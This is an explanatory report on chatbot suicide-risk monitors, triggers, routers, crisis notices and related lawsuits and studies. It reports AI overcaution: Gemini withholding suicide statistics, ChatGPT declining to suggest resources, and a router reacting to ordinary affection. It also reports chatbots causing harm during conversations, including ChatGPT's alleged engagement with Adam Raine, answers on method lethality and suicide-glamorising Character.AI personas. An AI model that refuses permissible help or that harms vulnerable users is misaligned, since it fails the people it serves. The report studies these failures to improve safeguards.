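A chatbot's own safety training can weaken in very long conversations, as OpenAI admitted in August 2025. The company also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content they should have blocked. It promised to research ways to keep safeguards working throughout a conversation and from one conversation to the next.

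### The Sword Health study

The monitor that Areias and colleagues built at Sword Health reads the whole conversation each time the user writes. The first of its three parts is a small, fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters that labels the latest message as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk of harm to others. The developers tuned this model to miss as few risks as possible, so its flag alone doesn't change the conversation.

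A flagged message goes to a check called a pass-gate, in which GPT-5-chat compares the flag with a written clinical policy. It should reject the flag on the joke about fonts. It should also reject the flag on the memory of being suicidal at 19, unless something else in the conversation suggests current risk. If it confirms a flag, the system adds a protocol to the chat model's instructions before the model replies. Under this protocol, the model should acknowledge what the person said, ask for clarification if the signs are ambiguous, and recommend suitable help. The protocol stays in force over the following turns so that the model doesn't restart the procedure with every message.

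The team tested this with the simulated patients described in the first section, using 200 profiles. After removing duplicates and two failed runs, it had 662 synthetic transcripts, some with the monitor on and others with it off, totaling 9,348 turns. Five licensed psychologists from outside the company's research team marked the turns where they saw a risk that called for action. Three to five of them read each profile's conversations, and a turn counted as risky if at least one psychologist marked it.

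In the 400 transcripts with the monitor on, it caught 92% of the risky conversations but only 57% of the risky turns. For example, if the psychologists mark turns 7 to 10 as risky and the monitor flags only turns 9 and 10, it has caught the conversation but missed half the risky turns. Misses after a confirmed flag matter less because the protocol is already in force, whereas earlier misses leave the chat model without guidance when the person first discloses a risk.

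The monitor was usually prompt. Among 264 risky conversations, its timing compared with the psychologists' was as follows.

| First flag | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than the psychologists | 5 | 1.9% |
| At the same turn | 146 | 55.3% |
| One turn late | 37 | 14.0% |
| Two or more turns late | 55 | 20.8% |

The monitor presumably never flagged the other 21 conversations (8%). On average it was about one turn late, but in a fifth of the conversations the chat model wrote at least two replies without the protocol after someone had seen a risk.

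The psychologists also disagreed about when risk began. In 426 conversations where at least two of them saw a risk, they chose the same turn in 61%, were one turn apart in 13% and further apart in 25%. The monitor's delay therefore looks less serious, especially because the study measured it from the turn where the first psychologist saw a risk. By that measure, any slower psychologist would also have been late. A rule requiring detection at the exact moment risk appears would be unworkable, because experts often disagree about when that is.

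The psychologists disagreed more about threats to others than about self-harm. When a risk counted only if most of them saw it, the share of correct flags for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%, while the results for self-harm barely changed. An operator that extends its monitor from suicide to violence should therefore expect more disputed flags.

The chat models' replies improved mostly because fewer of them were weak, meaning that the model noticed the risk but did too little. With the protocol, the estimated share of weak responses fell from 31.5% to 6.2% for GPT-5-chat and from 63.9% to 4.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. The psychologists saw no meaningful rise in overreaction, but they rated this only in risky conversations, and nobody measured how false alarms affect harmless ones.

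Other research helps explain why adding instructions works. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of crisis conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, tested 25 models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out a required step, such as naming the right service. Mock and colleagues found something similar in the chatbots' reasoning. When a chatbot missed the risk in its reasoning, 66% of replies failed. When it noticed the risk but didn't plan everything the situation called for, 58% failed, compared with 14% when it planned every required step. Noticing a risk apparently helps little unless the chatbot also plans a full response, although the cases with a full plan may have been easier.

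Nine of the study's ten authors list Sword Health, the monitor's developer, as an employer. The conversations were also fairly short, with a median of 13 turns. Detection didn't get measurably worse as they got longer, but only 47 had 19 or more turns. The study therefore can't show how the monitor would perform in an exchange that continues for weeks, or with a user who starts a new chat every night.

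### Notes that carry over between chats

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risk when a user starts a new chat. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT can use the note in a later conversation only if it bears on a serious safety concern. For example, a user might write on Monday that there is no point in going on, then open a new chat on Thursday to ask for help with a letter to a sister. The request would look ordinary without a record of Monday's message.

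OpenAI's summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The company keeps them for a limited time and says it doesn't use them for general memory or personalisation. Mental health specialists advised on when the system should create a summary and how long the model should consider it.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, in tests it designed to be difficult. It reports that safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within single long conversations, where the company had also updated its policies and training, they improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with summaries and those written without them.

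These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind them. A rise in safe responses from 40% to 60% is a 50% improvement, and so is a rise from 60% to 90%, but the first would leave 40% of responses unsafe and the second only 10%. The company also didn't publish how often it creates summaries about people who are not at risk, how long it keeps summaries, or whether users can see and correct them.

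Correction matters because the summaries aren't always accurate. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Unlike an error in a single flag, which affects one conversation, an error in a summary can affect every chat until the summary expires. Colorado's draft rules and New York's limits for minors may also conflict over records like these summaries.

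Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 after OpenAI's announcement and found it weak, but their results are compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI's work concentrated on acute danger, while the scripts Peart and colleagues used contained smaller signs that became concerning only as they added up. They also tested the model without ChatGPT's surrounding system. Together, the results suggest that progress on acute cases may not carry over to cases where milder signs build up slowly.

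### Other languages, teenagers and voice

Most of this evidence comes from English text. Guard models are classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The developers of one report that it covers 17 languages, and the developers of another report 119. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the models' training data in other languages relies substantially on machine translation from English. Translated data can include the Spanish for "I want to die", but not a local idiom that never appeared in the English original. *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, notes that idioms and indirect expressions of distress in Mexican Spanish differ materially from those in English.

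How much protection users lose depends on the language and the model. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave language models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and the safety judgements agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested child safety, including responses about self-harm, and found that weaker models did much worse in Urdu than in English, while stronger models mostly did not. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. All three papers cover more than suicide and mainly test chatbots, so they are indirect evidence about monitors.

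More direct evidence comes from *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), which found that translating calls into English could preserve a classifier's performance. An operator without a good Arabic monitor might therefore translate conversations first, though the result needs to be confirmed on other data. The study also shows that accuracy can be a misleading measure of a monitor. One model had 70% accuracy on a test because it labelled every call as negative, so it found none of the positive cases.

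Mock and colleagues ran the largest test here that focused on teenagers, with 32,555 simulated conversations across 18 chatbots. The simulated teenagers wrote short, casual messages with texting shorthand. When indirect signs of suicide risk came up, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time. A prompt that gave the user's age range and told the model to prioritise safety didn't change that figure, although it greatly reduced other failures, such as encouraging emotional dependence. Clinicians checked whether the messages sounded realistic, but no teenagers did. The study also didn't compare slang with standard English, so it can't show how many failures slang caused.

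Training a classifier on young people's conversations seems to help. On a category that combines self-harm, grooming and mental health, *YouthSafe* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.66 for its own classifier and 0.18 for Aegis, a general one. The YouthSafe classifier still found only 59% of the risky cases, and it missed some in which young people mentioned personal struggles or past trauma without stating an immediate risk.

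In voice chats, a monitor that reads only a transcript misses crying, slurring and long pauses. Models that process sound directly may not do much better. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested speech models on harmless-sounding questions about dangerous tools, asked in an agitated voice. The best model took the speaker's state into account in 20% of its answers. When text models received the same questions with the emotion described in words, the best did so in 88.8%. None of these speakers was suicidal, but the gap suggests that a separate component could help by detecting these cues in the audio and adding notes such as "the speaker is crying" to the monitor's transcript.

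Chatbots may also give less protective advice aloud. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four chatbots the same account of an injury after a fight. In the text apps, each chatbot told the user to get medical care in all 30 attempts. In the voice apps, the count fell to 25 for Claude and Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. Shorter spoken answers explain only part of this, because GPT's were about as long as its written ones. The study used one story about a physical injury, so it provides little evidence about suicide. Still, an operator can't assume that a safeguard tested in text will work the same way in speech.

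A transcript also leaves out how the chatbot sounds. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) used simulated users who disclosed a problem over seven turns and then asked for something like a daily check-in. At that point, OpenAI's realtime model spoke faster and more quietly than it had at the start. An output check limited to the text would miss this change, whatever its effect on the listener.

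## When detection should trigger action

When a monitor's self-harm score passes a threshold, the system records a flag, which means the text probably concerns self-harm. A trigger is a rule that connects a flag, or a pattern of flags, to a specific action. Without a trigger, the score has no effect. A single flag can set off several triggers or none. For example, one trigger might show the crisis notice if the self-harm score passes 0.30, and another might send an account to a reviewer if it gets three scores above 0.80 in a week.

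Operators need to distinguish flags from triggers because either can fail without the other. If a monitor gives a dangerous message a low score, the operator needs a better monitor, but better detection won't help when the monitor flags the message and no rule connects that flag to an action.

### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's software scored every message and image for self-harm as Adam sent it, and that the company's systems never stopped a conversation.

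The Raines say the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the original complaint gave the same totals.

A steady rise from two or three flags a week to 20 over those 19 weeks would produce only about 210 flags, so either some weeks were far above 20 or the total includes something else, such as ChatGPT's own replies. Where the lawyers give the scores, they don't explain how they obtained them. The family found the conversations on Adam's devices, which wouldn't normally hold a company's internal scores. The complaint names OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. If the lawyers ran the messages through it afterwards,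 the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but establishing what it detected at the time would require the company's logs.

The last photograph Adam sent, hours before his death, showed an immediate danger and scored 0%, according to the complaint. OpenAI responded to the problem of classifiers underestimating severity by tuning its thresholds. That helps with a message that scores just below the threshold, but no usable threshold would flag a score of zero. A trigger based on the account's history wouldn't have depended on the photograph, because the account already had months of flagged messages.

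The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, since ChatGPT already refuses requests for the text of copyrighted books. This shows that OpenAI can attach a firm action to a type of request, but not that ending the conversation is the right action when someone is suicidal. In the example they quote, ChatGPT refuses only one request, and the user can keep typing. They also allege that ChatGPT originally refused to answer questions about self-harm, until OpenAI instructed it in May 2024 to stay in the conversation and give users space to feel heard.

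OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

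Both accounts can be true. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT repeatedly responded to Adam's distress with the same kind of referral. The Raines say it lacked a further trigger for stronger action when referrals made no difference. Neither side has publicly matched the roughly 100 referrals to the 377 flags, so it isn't clear how many flagged messages received a referral.

No court has yet settled the dispute. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the ChatGPT cases to be handled jointly. The February order covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*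 (2026). In one of the newer suits, the family of a 15-year-old who died in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts.

A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability. If the court agrees, the families would probably rely more on negligence, which would make it more important whether a careful operator would have acted on flags like these.

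With hindsight, almost any rule based on repeated flags would have picked out Adam's account weeks before his death. The complaint can't show how many other accounts the same rule would have picked out, including those of novelists, nurses and people discussing a past suicide attempt as part of their recovery. To estimate that number, an operator needs to know how common real risk is among its users.

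### How much a flag tells an operator

The first section's formula for positive predictive value comes from counting people. If a share *b* of a service's *N* users are at risk, the monitor correctly flags sensitivity × *b* × *N* of them and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*) × *N* others. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels out *N*, so a larger service has more false flags, but the share of its flags that are false is the same.

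The table applies this to a million weekly users. The first row assumes a base rate of 0.15% and a very good monitor, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99. Each of the other rows changes one number.

| | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
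| Riskier users | 1% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| No missed cases | 0.15% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13.1% |
| Fewer false alarms | 0.15% | 0.95 | 0.999 | 1,425 | 999 | 58.8% |

In the first row, seven of every eight flags are wrong, but a flag still raises the odds that a user is at risk from about 1:666 to 1:7. Catching every case would barely increase the share of flags that are correct, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it more than fourfold. The second row might describe a mental health app, where about half of the same software's flags would be correct.

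These calculations depend on the base rate, which is hard to measure. The 0.15% is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for ChatGPT's weekly users, and the company warned that it might change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of the share at risk. If the share is still 0.15%, about 1.35 million people a week are at risk by this measure. The monitor in the first row would flag more than 10 million people, about 9 million of them wrongly.

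A monitor's errors also distort any estimate that relies on it. The monitor in the first row flags 1.14% of users, so an operator that counted its flags would get nearly eight times the true share. OpenAI's estimate also misses anything people don't type, so it leaves out someone who is planning suicide but uses ChatGPT only for recipes.

Accuracy is especially misleading when risk is this rare. The Raines cite OpenAI documentation that puts the Moderation API's accuracy on self-harm at up to 99.8%. But if 0.05% of messages show risk, as OpenAI estimates, a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly.

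### Why users and messages don't mix

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for messages, 0.05%, also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Because the two estimates use different criteria, dividing one by the other doesn't show how many such messages a person at risk sends.

It is a mistake to measure a monitor's accuracy on messages and then assume the same accuracy for people. Suppose a monitor correctly clears 99% of harmless messages, and someone who isn't at risk sends 100 messages in a week. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor clears all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. About 63% of such users would therefore receive at least one false flag that week. To clear every message from 99% of these users, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

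In practice, errors aren't independent, because a person who jokes about dying will probably do so again. False flags are therefore concentrated on fewer people, which is better for most users but worse for those who joke. Sensitivity is higher over a whole conversation than on a single turn, because a person at risk often sends several messages that the monitor could flag. This is partly why the Sword Health monitor did much better on risky conversations than on risky turns.

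False flags also accumulate over time. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users each week, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 41% of them at least once in a year.

Adam Raine's family alleges that his chatbot use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" here means messages, a teenager who sent 300 a day about homework would get about 21 false flags a week from a monitor that is 99% specific per message. That is roughly the number of flags the family reports for Adam in April, so a trigger based on a raw count of flags would treat the two teenagers alike.

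Dividing the number of flags by the number of messages doesn't solve this. By the complaint's figures, Adam's flags and his use both grew roughly tenfold, so the flagged share of his messages may hardly have changed while his situation got much worse. An operator would do better to combine the count with severity. The homework user's false flags would mostly have low scores and look harmless on a second reading, whereas the Raines say 23 messages scored above 90%.

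### What each mistake costs

Once an operator has an estimate of the risk, it still has to decide how much risk justifies an action. Suppose *p* is the probability that a user is at risk, given everything the system knows. Acting on someone who isn't at risk has a cost, C_FP, for a false positive. Failing to act for someone who is at risk has another cost, C_FN, for a false negative. Then:

- the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP
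- the expected cost of not acting is *p* × C_FN.

Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second. Rearranged, the rule is to act when

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the problem is real. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1%.

C_FN is the harm that a particular action would have averted, on average. It is less than the full loss from a death, because no action prevents every death. Both C_FN and C_FP differ from one action to the next. The values below are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how widely the thresholds can vary.

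| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline notice | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Call to a parent | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Call to the police | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |

A needless notice takes a few seconds to read, but a needless call to a parent can reveal something a teenager wasn't ready to share, or expose them to a parent who reacts badly. A needless police visit can leave someone frightened or injured. Other users may also stop telling a chatbot the truth if they expect it to contact their parents or the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy amounts to treating the harm from a false alarm as too great for any score to justify the call.

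In this example, a flag from the general chatbot's monitor has a 12.5% chance of being right, which justifies the notice but neither of the calls. The same flag on a service with a base rate of 1% has a 49% chance of being right, which justifies telling a parent but not the police. If an unnecessary notice did so little harm that the threshold for showing it fell to 0.1%, the base rate of 0.15% would exceed that threshold without any flag, and the operator should give everyone a permanent link to a hotline.

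Operators can meet a higher threshold for action by checking flagged users a second time. Suppose a second monitor, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, checks the 11,410 users flagged in the first example. It would confirm about 1,280 of the true flags and 500 of the false ones, so 72% of confirmed flags would be correct. However, the number of people missed would rise from 75 to about 220. These figures assume that the two monitors' errors are independent, which is optimistic when both analyze the same text.

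A classifier's score usually differs from the *p* in this rule, because many classifiers learn from collections in which risky examples are far more common than in real use. If half the examples in a collection are risky, and 90% of those scored 0.90 are risky, the same score implies a risk of only about 1.3% for a user drawn from a population with a base rate of 0.15%. The scores in the Raine complaint also estimate whether a text contains self-harm content, not whether its writer is in danger. But the base rate is too low a starting point for someone who has already described several attempts, because that history raises the probability before the monitor reads the next message. This is the strongest argument for triggers that take earlier conversations into account.

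The rule also leaves open whose losses count. An operator that considers only its own legal exposure in California will set a low threshold for notices, but it might set a very high one for calls to parents, because it has to provide the staff time and handle the complaints while most of the benefit goes to the family.

### Can one legal trigger serve all three?

A legislature could make every duty apply under the same condition SB 243 uses for referrals, when a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The same words from a user would then lead to a notice, a call to a parent and a call to the police.

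A court can compare a single trigger with the transcript without needing to understand scores, and users can know in advance what will happen. A single trigger also limits the operator's discretion, and the Raine complaint shows why families want that. An operator that chooses its own trigger for stronger action can set it too high for anything to reach.

But the phrase can't fit thresholds this far apart. If it triggered police calls, the monitor in the first example would send officers to 11,410 people per million users every week, and 9,985 of those visits would be mistakes. If courts or operators read the phrase narrowly to avoid this, people with vaguer or earlier signs would lose the notice, even though showing it has almost no downside.

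A better monitor wouldn't solve this. Suicidal ideation ranges from a passing wish to a definite plan, and most people who express it aren't in immediate danger. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 of them is. Someone flagged by a perfect detector of suicidal ideation would then have a 5% chance of being in immediate danger, which is enough to justify the notice but far too low to justify either call in the table. If the system called the police about everyone it flagged, 19 out of 20 calls would be about people who weren't in immediate danger.

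The phrase therefore works as a trigger only for the notice, which is how SB 243 uses it. Stronger actions need separate triggers, and several states have started to write them, with phrases such as "continues to express" in Oregon and "credible and imminent threat" in SB 1119. Discretion remains a worry because each added phrase gives the operator another judgement to make. Legislatures could reduce that worry by requiring operators to state a separate trigger for each action and report how often each trigger is met. An operator that reported hundreds of severe flags and no escalations would then have to explain why it had not escalated any of them.

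### Age estimation

Some triggers apply only to minors, so the system must determine which users are minors. Many operators can't rely on the age entered at sign-up alone, since a child can type any birth year. They can use a second classifier to estimate age, and its estimate affects how the system responds when the monitor detects danger.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the model considers signals such as the times of day when someone uses the account, how long it has existed and the user's stated age. If it predicts that a user is under 18, the account gets stricter limits on content, including depictions of self-harm. A later prediction can also move an adult's account into the teen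 version, but the user can leave it by verifying their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often its age estimates are wrong. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have ended up in teen mode and that some object to giving up privacy to prove their age. These reports show that errors happen but not how common they are. Complaints are also poor evidence of how often the system takes teenagers for adults, which is the more dangerous error, because those teenagers, unlike adults who lose features, mostly have no reason to complain.

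A hypothetical service with a million users shows how errors in the age model and the risk monitor combine. If 10% of users are under 18, and the age model correctly identifies 90% of them and 95% of adults, it would treat 10,000 teenagers as adults and 45,000 adults as teenagers. A third of the accounts in teen mode would then belong to adults. At a base rate of 0.15%, 150 of the 100,000 teenagers would be at risk. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.95 would flag about 142 of them, of whom about 128 would be in teen mode. The other 14 would be flagged correctly but get the response meant for adults. Parents can receive an alert only for those of the 128 whose accounts they have linked.

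The two age errors affect each trigger differently. An adult in teen mode may see more notices and lose some content, but a parental alert can't go out unless a parent has linked an account. A teenager in adult mode may lose the alert altogether. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that only the teenager can complete the age check if a parent thinks the account was moved to adult status by mistake. A teenager who doesn't want a parent to know has little reason to complete it, and even after the check shows that the user is under 18, the family may need to reconnect the accounts.

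By the cost rule, an operator should apply the safety triggers for minors at a fairly low probability that the user is a minor, even if it demands stronger evidence before restricting what an adult can read. It should also use what users have already told it about their age. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16.

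## What the chatbot does once a trigger fires

The mildest response to a flag is a crisis notice beside the chat. Stronger responses change the reply, the model, the level of checking or the user's access to the service.

### Crisis notices

On Claude.ai, the banner with local helplines also links to a safety plan, which is a short personal list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. The non-profit Koko provides the plan, which takes about five minutes to make. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and it won't appear again for about two hours. Anthropic deliberately shows the banner to a wide group, including people who are worried about someone else and people writing fiction about suicide, so the novelist from the section on the laws would probably see it.

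The two-hour gap keeps the banner from becoming a nuisance. But if someone's state worsens 20 minutes after seeing it, no new banner appears, and Claude itself has to make any further referral. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a different approach in Google's chatbot, Gemini. A panel lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline in one touch, and once it has appeared, that option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This suits people who aren't ready to use it at first, although users may stop noticing an option that is always there.

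Inflection AI published its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) under California's law. Under the protocol, the company's chatbot, Pi, acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and, in the same conversation, directs them to local services through ThroughLine, the directory that Anthropic also uses. An outdated number in that directory could therefore reach users of both companies' chatbots.

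In 2024, Character.AI announced a pop-up that appears when a user types certain phrases about self-harm or suicide, so it has the weaknesses of any keyword list. Futurism found characters on the platform that were devoted to suicide, some of which glamorised it. The pop-up reacts to what the user types, so it does nothing about what these characters write.

### Changing the reply

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give what it calls safe completions, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest with care. If someone asks how to hurt themselves and how to tell their sister they are struggling, the model should refuse the first request and help with the second. When a monitor confirms a risk, an operator can also change the reply by giving the model additional instructions, as Sword Health does.

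The user sees an ordinary reply with something left out. The model can leave out too much or too little, and a 2025 RAND Corporation study found both errors. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that Gemini wouldn't tell the RAND researchers how many Americans die by suicide each year. ChatGPT declined to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, yet ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about how lethal particular methods are.

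Newer models seem to refuse fewer harmless requests. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects. But clinicians don't always agree on the right response. When they rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

Meta's approach to teenagers has changed in tone. In September 2025 the company said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers and would point them to expert resources instead, according to Claims Journal (2025). Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a response that acknowledges the teenager's feelings, offers helplines and encourages them to talk to a parent or other trusted adult. Meta also alerts supervising parents.

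### OpenAI's router

An operator can also have a different model write the reply. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced on September 2 that ChatGPT would soon switch to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. A recently introduced router, which chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, would make the switch. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI said they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

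Testing began later that month. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that routing happens "on a per-message basis" and is temporary. If someone writes "I can't do this any more" and then asks about a spreadsheet, the safer model might answer the first message and the user's chosen model the second. OpenAI says the router uses the context of the conversation, so earlier messages can still affect each routing decision. ChatGPT doesn't notify users of the switch, but it will name the active model if they ask.

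Turley said the router responded to "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. Users soon complained that it reacted to ordinary affection. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus. The chosen model handled "Distil that last reply for me", but the router sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety.

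This evidence is weak because it comes from one user, who relied on another chatbot to analyse the data, and because something other than the wording may explain why the router treated the two requests differently. The labels suggest that ChatGPT switched models, but 48 exchanges can't show how often this happened to other people. The Decoder reports that several users saw similar behaviour and that some found it patronising. Others welcomed the router, according to BusinessGhana.

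Even an accurate router would produce complaints like these, because rare errors on single messages soon add up for people who chat a lot.

The benefit of switching models depends on how much better the second model is. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians working with OpenAI found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Switching a distressed user from GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5 could therefore have helped considerably. A switch between two equally careful models would mostly change the tone.

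OpenAI soon changed where the router sent sensitive conversations. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), from October they would go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, so that help came faster. The company had also just retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress, so switching mattered less for people already using that model.

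It isn't clear how much routing ChatGPT does in late 2026. OpenAI's May 2026 account of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations describes training and safety summaries but doesn't mention the router. The company doesn't appear to have said whether it has retired the router.

### Closer checking, pauses and bans

After a flag, an operator can check the rest of the conversation more closely. It might send every message to the slower monitor, lower the threshold, or hold each reply until an output check finishes. The user would notice at most a delay.

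The arithmetic from the previous section shows why closer checking of flagged users makes sense. In the main example there, a flagged user had a 12.5% chance of being at risk, compared with 0.15% for users in general. Suppose the operator checks flagged users with a more sensitive setting that catches 99% of people at risk but wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the errors are independent, about 59% of the new flags would be right. If the operator used that setting for everyone, only about 1.5% of the flags would be right. Closer checking fails if it ends too soon or if the user can escape it by opening a new chat, and it achieves little without a further trigger.

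The gentlest form of pause is a reminder to take a break, which ChatGPT shows during long sessions and users can ignore. A firm pause would block new messages for a set period. Some products let therapists control such pauses, but the large chatbots have mostly relied on refusing to continue the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz summarise Google's policy in February 2026 as redirecting users to crisis resources "without continuing the conversation" when a prompt was very likely about suicide or self-harm. The panel that Google announced in April is designed for conversations that continue.

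Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end a chat as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI models and intended it for rare cases, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*. Ending a chat this way isn't a crisis response. An operator that paused the chat of someone in crisis couldn't tell whether they had calmed down, called a friend or opened a different chatbot.

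The strongest step is an account ban, which a user can trigger without breaking any rule about self-harm. Claude.ai is for adults only, so if a user says they are under 18, Anthropic's classifiers flag the conversation for review, and the company disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. A 16-year-old who mentions their age while describing suicidal thoughts might therefore see the crisis banner and later lose the account. Character.AI took a broader step in late 2025, when it said it would largely bar minors from talking to its chatbots, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*.

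A ban stops the service from doing further harm if the person stays away. But they may open a new account with no record of past risk, or move to a service with weaker safeguards.

### Do people use the hotline?

State laws rely mainly on crisis referrals, so it matters whether people act on them. Much of the evidence comes from search engines, which have shown hotline notices for over a decade.

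Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the first two. Users of the two engines did not differ significantly in any of the four places in how often they searched about suicide again. People who clicked on a notice were only slightly less likely to make another suicide-related search (38.6%) than those who didn't (40.1%).

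The study's test statistics imply that only about 1.5% of the 49,950 people in one comparison clicked on a notice. But the researchers couldn't observe phone calls, and people can dial a number without clicking on it. They found no sign that notices did harm and recommended keeping them. The only factor they could link to later searches for prevention information was how many of the other search results discouraged suicide, so those results may matter more than the notice.

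*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, a randomised trial, offers some support for this. The trial's advertisement appeared on search pages that probably already had a hotline banner. Many people still clicked on the advertisement, and a large number then called the national hotline from the page it led to. Apparently, some people who ignore a banner will call if the same help is presented differently.

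There is less evidence on chatbots. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated with the repeated advice to call and went to sleep. Yet 60% took another step that clinicians recommend: 22% used a coping technique, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative.

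These results probably don't represent everyone who sees a referral. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity, most respondents were satisfied with the chatbot, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had died. Only four respondents said they had been actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, so a helpline may not have been the right service for many of the others.

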